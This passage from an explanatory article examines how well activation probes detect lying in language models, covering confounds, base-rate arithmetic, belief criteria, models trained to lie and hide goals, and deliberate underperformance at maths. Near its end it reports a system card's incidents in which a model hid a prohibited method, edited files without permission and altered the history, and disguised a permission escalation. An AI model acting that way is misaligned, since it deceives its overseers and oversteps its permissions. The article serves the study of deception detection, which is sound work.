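Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own linear probe on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, in both positive and negative form, and on questions with a forced answer. For example, the model is told to answer "No" whatever the question, and is asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labelled honest, although it disobeys the prompt and has a probability of less than 1%. Because the honest answer is unlikely and disobedient in part of the training data, the probe can't rely on likelihood or obedience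 to detect honesty.

On Llama, the new probe scored 0.980 with separate prompts, 0.976 with the shared character's prompt and 1.000 on all three tests. Von Klinski and colleagues say the perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because they built the training data to remove those two confounds. The scores show that what the probe learned from forced answers about chemistry carries over to arithmetic in brackets, but not how it would perform on a confound that nobody had thought of.

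Persona belief is the more informative test because the training data did not target it. The full probe scored 1.000 on Llama and 0.999 on Gemma 3, while a version without the forced answers scored 0.791 and 0.000. Training against two confounds seems to have also removed a third confound.

The 0.976 calls for a little more caution. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe after studying why others had failed on the same characters, so these characters are not entirely new data for it. Most of the improvement over the probe trained on plain statements, which had scored 0.607, came from reading the activations at the marker that ends the model's turn instead of at the last word of the statement. That change alone raised the score to 0.898. Putting the statements in chat format made almost no difference (0.885), and the forced answers brought the score to 0.976. On compliance, however,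 the improvement came from the forced answers, as the earlier versions never scored above 0.164.

On Gemma 3 with the shared prompt, the new probe scored 0.900, below the DolusChat probe's 0.934. It did worst on fictional characters, scoring only 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models are trained on so much text about worlds like Harry Potter's that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real world.

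### Passing every test and still failing

The study's most instructive result came from the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4. When both role-play answers followed the character's prompt, the probe's AUROC was 0.171, so it rated the false answer as more honest in about 83% of comparisons. Without this test, it would have looked like an excellent lie detector, because it scored 1.000 on the role-play answers with their own prompts, 1.000 for likelihood and persona belief, and 0.990 for compliance.

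Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain. One candidate is whether the reply matches what the model's character believes. A conspiracy theorist who says that the Moon landing was real is, in a sense, not saying what he thinks, and the model may represent this when asked whether it lied. The test with Nora would miss this confound because her prompt explicitly allows the reply to disagree with her. If lying is defined by the character's beliefs, the probe would be mostly right.

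### The same words, honest and dishonest

A stricter control compares lies and honest answers that use exactly the same words, so a detector that depends on wording can't separate them. Al Zami and colleagues found 190 of Llama's knowledge reports that read only "I do not know the answer." In 78 cases, the model had shown that it did know, and the other 112 reports were honest.

They used this to test directions derived from role-play, each calculated as a model's average activations when playing deceptive characters minus its average when playing honest ones. They also scored the same answers along 1,000 random directions. At Llama's middle layer, every role-play direction's score fell within the range that covered 95% of the random directions' scores. The role-play directions had been responding mainly to the words of a denial.

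Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction for knowledge from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They put the same scripted denials after all the questions and subtracted one group's average from the other's. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly on two of the four models, narrowly on a third and not at all on the last. But although the answers were worded the same, the questions still differed. A classifier given only the text correctly distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions 95% of the time, and 86% of the time on a later set of closely matched questions.

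*Telling FIBS* reports much better results with a bigger probe, a small neural network that reads many tokens and six layers at once. The researchers tested it on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, so that its denials were similar but only the denial of its own goal was a lie. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that hid the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at maths.

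When one model is asked about different goals, the topic of the question is a possible confound. The researchers also compared two models that both deny having the same goal, when only one of them has it. The probe separated these denials with an AUROC of 0.995. This comparison holds the topic fixed, but the models were trained differently, which may also affect their activations. Each comparison controls for the other's confound, so together they are stronger evidence than either alone. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose simpler probes had done poorly on them.

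However, the bigger probe may not have been necessary. The researchers also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

### Reversed tests and control games

In the control game that Lee and colleagues used in the scanner, selfishness varies but nobody can lie about the money. Von Klinski and colleagues' tests for probes address a different question because they vary both truth and the confound, always in opposite directions.

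Suppose that a probe's honesty score is

score = a × truth + b × compliance

where truth is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and compliance is 1 if the answer follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. In the compliance test, the true answer scores a and the false one scores b. The probe gets a perfect AUROC whenever a is greater than b. With a = 3 and b = 2 it passes easily, although compliance still has a large effect. If a true answer broke two such instructions and a false one followed both, the scores would be 3 and 4, and the probe would be wrong.

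A control game would expose this by comparing two true answers, one compliant and one not, whose scores would differ by 2. Lee and colleagues' correction, dual-goal tuning, is meant to bring b to zero. A reversed test can only show which of the two effects is larger, so the near-zero scores on compliance mean that b was greater than a, not that the earlier probes detected nothing about truth.

Probe researchers could easily run both kinds of test by including all four combinations of true or false and compliant or non-compliant answers. They can also put any answer after any prompt. Brain-scanning studies have no equivalent, because a volunteer who is made to read out a statement is no longer choosing what to say.

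Some imaging studies control for the intention to mislead, which the tests for probes do not. In *Deceptive but Not Honest Manipulative Actions Are Associated with Increased Interaction*, 24 volunteers tried throughout to mislead a computer opponent about which way an arrow pointed, sometimes with a false claim and sometimes with a true one that they hoped it would reject. Two frontal regions interacted more strongly only when the claim was false. *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context* also compares ordinary lies with deception by telling the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues' tests contain no true statements meant to deceive, so a probe that scored perfectly on all of them might still miss a model that misleads people without saying anything false.

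Adding more tests helps, but no set of tests can cover every confound. Truth and three yes-or-no confounds can occur in 16 combinations, and truth and ten such confounds in 2,048. Researchers can balance these combinations only for confounds they have already thought of. Once a confound has been included in the training data, passing the test for it is weak evidence that the probe will handle a different one. Researchers could better estimate how often a probe will fail by having other people write tests after it is finished, using confounds its designers did not know about.

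## From a probe's score to a claim about intent, from 2023

Concluding that a model meant to deceive because an honesty probe fired is a reverse inference, like concluding that a person is engaged in a particular mental process because a brain region is active. By Poldrack's formula, the strength of the inference depends on how often the probe fires when a model is deceiving, how often it fires when the model is honest, and how common deception is. It also depends on what researchers counted as deception when they measured those rates.

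### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a probe flags 95% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones, close to the rates that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues originally reported. A flag then has a Bayes factor of 95, about forty times Poldrack's figure for Broca's area and language. If 1 answer in 100 is deceptive, then among 10,000 answers the probe flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. Of the 194 flagged answers, 95, or 49%, are deceptive. The table shows results for the same probe when deception is more or less common.

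| Deceptive answers | Correct alarms per million answers | False alarms per million answers | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Catching more of the deceptive answers would barely help in the last row. Even if a probe caught all of them, only 1% of its alarms would be correct. For 90% to be correct at that base rate, the probe could wrongly flag only about 1 in 95,000 honest answers. To be 95% confident that a probe was that good, researchers would have to run it on about 285,000 honest answers without a false alarm.

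### Why nobody knows the two rates

Researchers who want to count the deceptive answers that a model gives in normal use need a way to recognise them, which is what the probe was supposed to provide. They could try to work backwards from the share of answers that the probe flags. If it catches a fraction r of deceptive answers and wrongly flags a fraction f of honest ones, then

base rate = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

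With r = 95% and f = 1%, the probe flags 1.0094% of answers if 1 in 10,000 is deceptive, and exactly 1% if none are. An error of 0.01 percentage points in f would therefore double the estimated rate of deception or reduce it to zero.

Anthropic's system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports one class of misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and no long-horizon strategic deception. These figures suggest that serious cases are rare, but they include only what the monitoring caught. The base rate also depends on the situation. The same card describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to follow system-prompt instructions to assert things it knows are false.

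The false alarm rate seems easier to measure, because researchers can run a probe on ordinary conversations, but the result depends on which conversations they choose. Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds of three detectors so that each flagged 1% of answers to Alpaca, a standard collection of everyday instructions. People also ask models to write crime novels, rehearse negotiations and play characters, and probes can mistake honest answers in a role for lies. Suppose that 5% of a model's honest answers are given in a role, and that the probe flags 30% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall false alarm rate is then 2.45%. If 1 answer in 100 is deceptive, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 49% to 28%.

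### Does a model have beliefs to detect?

Measuring either rate requires examples with reliable labels, and whether a false answer counts as a lie depends on what the model believes. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) examined two methods meant to read beliefs from activations.

One was Azaria and Mitchell's, which they rebuilt for Meta's LLaMA 30B. The rebuilt probes judged scientific statements with 81% to 83% accuracy. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they scored 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. After the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies were added to the training data, the probes still reached only 53% to 60%. They had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in positive sentences but not in negative ones. Later researchers trained probes on both kinds of sentence,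 which fixes this fault.

The other method was the one that Burns and colleagues had designed to work without labels. It takes a statement and its negation, and the probe gives each a number between 0 and 1, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second pushes one of them towards zero, so that the probe doesn't give 0.5 to every sentence. But a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one also has a loss of zero, whether or not the sentences are true. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes mostly did this. At two of the three layers they averaged more than 0.96 for positive sentences and less than 0.04 for negated ones, and accuracy at all three layers was between 50% and 57%. Burns and colleagues had included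 a step to hide the grammatical difference, but it didn't work on these sentences.

Adding more logical constraints would not show whether a probe detects all true statements or only those that are also commonly believed. The probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1, so a probe for commonly believed truths would pass the same consistency test. Labels cannot settle the question either, because researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and nearly all of these are also widely believed and easy to check online.

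Levinstein and Herrmann add that even an accurate probe may not measure what the model believes. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them, and he buys shares according to his own predictions.

Levinstein and Herrmann treat it as an empirical question whether language models keep track of what is true. They argue that doing so may be a good way to predict text, so a system built only to predict the next word could still have beliefs. Some critics had argued that such a system cannot have any, which Levinstein and Herrmann say confuses a system's goal with its means.

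In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four criteria, each a matter of degree, for calling something inside a model a belief.

| Criterion | What it requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects the model should know | Other properties coincide with truth in any set of statements that people can label |
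| Coherence | Rephrased statements get the same answer, and negated ones the opposite | Many properties besides truth are coherent |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works for cities, numbers and other subjects | Truth directions have differed even between positive and negative statements |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it decides what to write | Honest and deceptive models would both do better with true beliefs, but would behave differently |

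Most tests of honesty probes concern the first three. For the fourth, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest changing the activations. If a researcher pushes the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should become less likely to choose an umbrella when asked what to take out in the rain.

A representation that met all four criteria would show what a model believes, and comparing those beliefs with its output would reveal lies. A claim about intent needs more evidence, because it also concerns what the model was trying to achieve.

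### Why clear cases of deception are scarce

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argued that the main obstacle to progress is a lack of examples that anyone can confidently label. They focused on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something, and gave three reasons why apparent examples may not qualify.

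Deceptive behaviour can be automatic. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. To test this, researchers have to change what the other party seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes too. For example, a dog may whine at the door because whining has previously got it into the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it needs to go out, it is probably not thinking about the owner's beliefs.

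The model may also be playing a role. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, a secret service agent has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it described its own posture and steady gaze, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

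Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to make the model say otherwise. Under the MASK prompts, by contrast, the model nearly always went back to calling itself Gemini when asked to stop role-playing. A model that calls itself Qwen may therefore be sincere, even though it contradicts what it says elsewhere.

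Smith and colleagues also consider several ways around these problems. One is to look for known falsehoods instead of deception, but this still requires knowing what the model believes. It also misses some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. Another approach is to take labels from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models, which struggle to carry out complex deception without writing it down. But this approach labels any unwritten deception as honest, so researchers can't tell whether a detector responds to deception or to text about deception.

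Their standard is demanding, and it is hardest to meet in conversations, because a chatbot's words are its only behavior. Smith and colleagues suggest that software agents may provide better evidence, since an agent can report something different from what it did.

### Models trained to lie, with their beliefs checked

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to supply the missing labels. They first reviewed seven families of existing models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied. Many were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. When asked about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, the ordinary Llama model said it had them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

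They therefore trained their 13 models from Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, which write out their reasoning. For each, they wrote a system prompt that described a hidden behaviour and told the model to think about it openly but deny it in its answers. They collected responses to about 2,000 questions, had another AI make small corrections, removed the system prompt, and trained the model on the corrected responses. One model was trained to believe that its user is a woman. When asked about the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is a woman and should deny knowing, then replies that it has no information.

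Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies in which the reasoning clearly showed the belief. They also tested whether the belief affected other tasks, because they had trained the models on such reasoning and the models might have learned to write it without holding the belief. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the same model chose the feminine "allée". The gender models acted on the belief in 60% of such tasks when based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when based on Qwen 3.6. Models trained to do badly at maths in English mentioned this plan on 94% of new maths questions, including some disguised as interview puzzles.

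Both probes that Cooney and colleagues tested did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. An AI judge that read the reasoning as well as the answers did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected lies that were evident from the models' reasoning, which favours such a judge. They acknowledge a more general circularity, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Verified lies therefore include only those that some method can detect, which may exclude the lies that matter most.

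These models supply much better labels for lying than earlier datasets did. In one part of Liars' Bench, by comparison, an AI checker disagreed with the official correct answer for 34% of the examples labelled as lies. But the new models don't supply labels for strategic deception. The model that hides its user's gender denies knowing it because it was trained to, and it gains nothing if the user believes the denial. Its lies can be used to measure how well a probe detects a contradiction between belief and answer, but they provide little evidence of how well the probe detects a plan to mislead.

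### The case for prediction alone

Perhaps none of this matters to someone who only wants to prevent harm. Ritchie and colleagues describe brain–machine interfaces, which decode brain activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb. The engineers who build them pay little attention to whether the decoder reads signals as the brain does, and they don't need to, because they can judge it by whether the cursor goes where the user wants. By the same reasoning, if a monitor for AI models predicts bad outcomes, such as a deleted file or a falsified report, nobody has to show that the model uses what the probe reads, or that the probe's direction means "deception".

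One advantage of this view is that it replaces disputed labels with events that people can check. Another is that developers can use an imperfect monitor now instead of waiting for a theory of belief. Cooney and colleagues call a modest version of this view the "weak hope" for lie detectors, which is that a detector could be one of many auditing tools, useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. They also point out that a model could have a harmful goal without being aware of it, and that even a perfect lie detector would then miss the goal.

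The argument works well for deciding which answers to examine. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the probe with the 95% detection rate flags 10,094 of a million answers, and 95 of these are deceptive. A random sample of the same size would contain about one. If a second check caught 90% of the flagged deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones, about 86 deceptive answers and 100 honest ones would remain, which people could read in a few days. But the second check must make different mistakes from the first. If both flag crime novels as lies, the second will remove few of the false alarms.

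### Where prediction is not enough

Someone moving a cursor through a brain–machine interface sees every mistake at once and can correct it. The operator of a deception monitor may never learn about the lies it missed, so the monitor can keep failing. The comparison therefore fits harms that come to light on their own, like a deleted file, better than it fits successful deception.

Assigning blame also takes more than predicting false statements. If a model gives a customer false figures, the right response depends on whether it made a mistake, followed an instruction or tried to mislead. Cooney and colleagues note that a single dangerous action may be an error that is unlikely to recur, while evidence of a harmful goal is a reason to expect more harm. A high probe score that could equally come from role-play can't distinguish these cases, however well the probe predicts false statements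 on average.

To use a probe for assurance that a model is honest, developers have to draw a conclusion from the probe not firing. Cooney and colleagues' "strong hope" is that a detector could support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal and knows that it does. They ask the model whether it has one, it denies it, and the probe doesn't fire. The table shows how much this should reassure them if the probe flags 1% of honest denials.

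| Share of lying denials the probe catches | Probability of such a goal after no alarm |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2% |
| 79% | 5% |
| 31% | 15% |
| 5% | 19% |

The last two rows match the balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.52 that Cooney and colleagues measured for their two probes on models trained to lie. Asking twenty questions instead of one would help only if the probe's misses were independent. If the probe can't detect this particular model's lies, it will miss them on all twenty questions.

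A predictor works in new situations only if what it learned still holds. Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a system prompt told Qwen to hide its user's gender. It did worse on the models trained to behave the same way. The lie was the same, so the training had probably changed the signal the probe relied on.

Smith and colleagues explain why there may be no common signal of deception. A chess program can regularly play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without containing anything that represents "discovered attack". Each such move may come out of its search for good moves. Deception could likewise be a pattern in what a model does, with a different cause each time. But when Cooney and colleagues tested prompted lies in 31 models, all four of their detectors tended to work better on more capable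 models. That is some evidence that stronger models represent honesty more clearly, at least when a prompt tells them to lie.

### The Claude Mythos Preview system card

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview with a section on cases where the model covered up wrongdoing. The newsletter kenhuangus describes three. In one, an early version got the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then disguised how accurate its answer was. In another, it edited files without permission and altered the change history to hide this. In the third, it tried to get around a block on its permissions by disguising the step that raised them. Such incidents occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions.

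Anthropic also examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder and found that features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these incidents. According to kenhuangus, this "confirmed what the behavior implied". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* also mentions these features.

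The conclusion that the model was hiding something is well supported, mostly by the model's behavior. Suppose the altered change history alone makes concealment 90% likely, and the active features have a Bayes factor of 3 in favor of concealment. Together they make concealment 96% likely. If the same features were active in a random interaction, where the prior is 0.001%, the probability of concealment would be 0.003%.

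To estimate the real Bayes factor, researchers would need to know how often the features are active when the subject is similar but the model is concealing nothing, for example when it reads about a burglar or edits a change history with permission. A label such as "avoiding suspicion" fits those cases too. Choosing features after an incident also raises the same problem as the 2007 voter study, because among thousands of features, researchers can usually find a few whose labels fit the story.

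Anthropic had better evidence than the voter study about whether the model uses these features. As hugobowne explains in *White-Box Interpretability*, the analysis picked out causally important features by gradient attribution, which estimates how much a small change in each feature would alter the output. Anthropic went further with evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) by directly inhibiting its internal representations. Such evidence can show that a feature affects behaviour, but the feature could still be mislabelled.

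The features were also useful for triage. hugobowne's *Section 4b* describes a system that sampled transcripts during training, flagged those in which a feature such as deception was above its 99th percentile, and then grouped and filtered them. A threshold like this flags about 1% of transcripts whether or not any are deceptive. If 0.001% of transcripts involved concealment, a million transcripts would produce about 10,000 flags, 10 of them for actual cases. The threshold is a reasonable way to choose which transcripts to read, and the later filtering suggests that Anthropic used it that way.

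Another of the card's findings depends much more heavily on the activations. According to Failure First, Anthropic found evidence in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. The true rate could be higher or lower, depending on the method's errors. By the base-rate formula, if the method catches 95% of real cases and has a false alarm rate of 1%, the true rate is 30%. If the false alarm rate is 20% instead, the true rate is 12%. If the method catches only 60% of real cases, with a false alarm rate of 1%, the true rate is 47%. Researchers could look for false alarms in ordinary conversations, where nobody is testing the model. But a model may wonder about being tested there too, so they would again need to know what it was thinking to work out how often the method was wrong.
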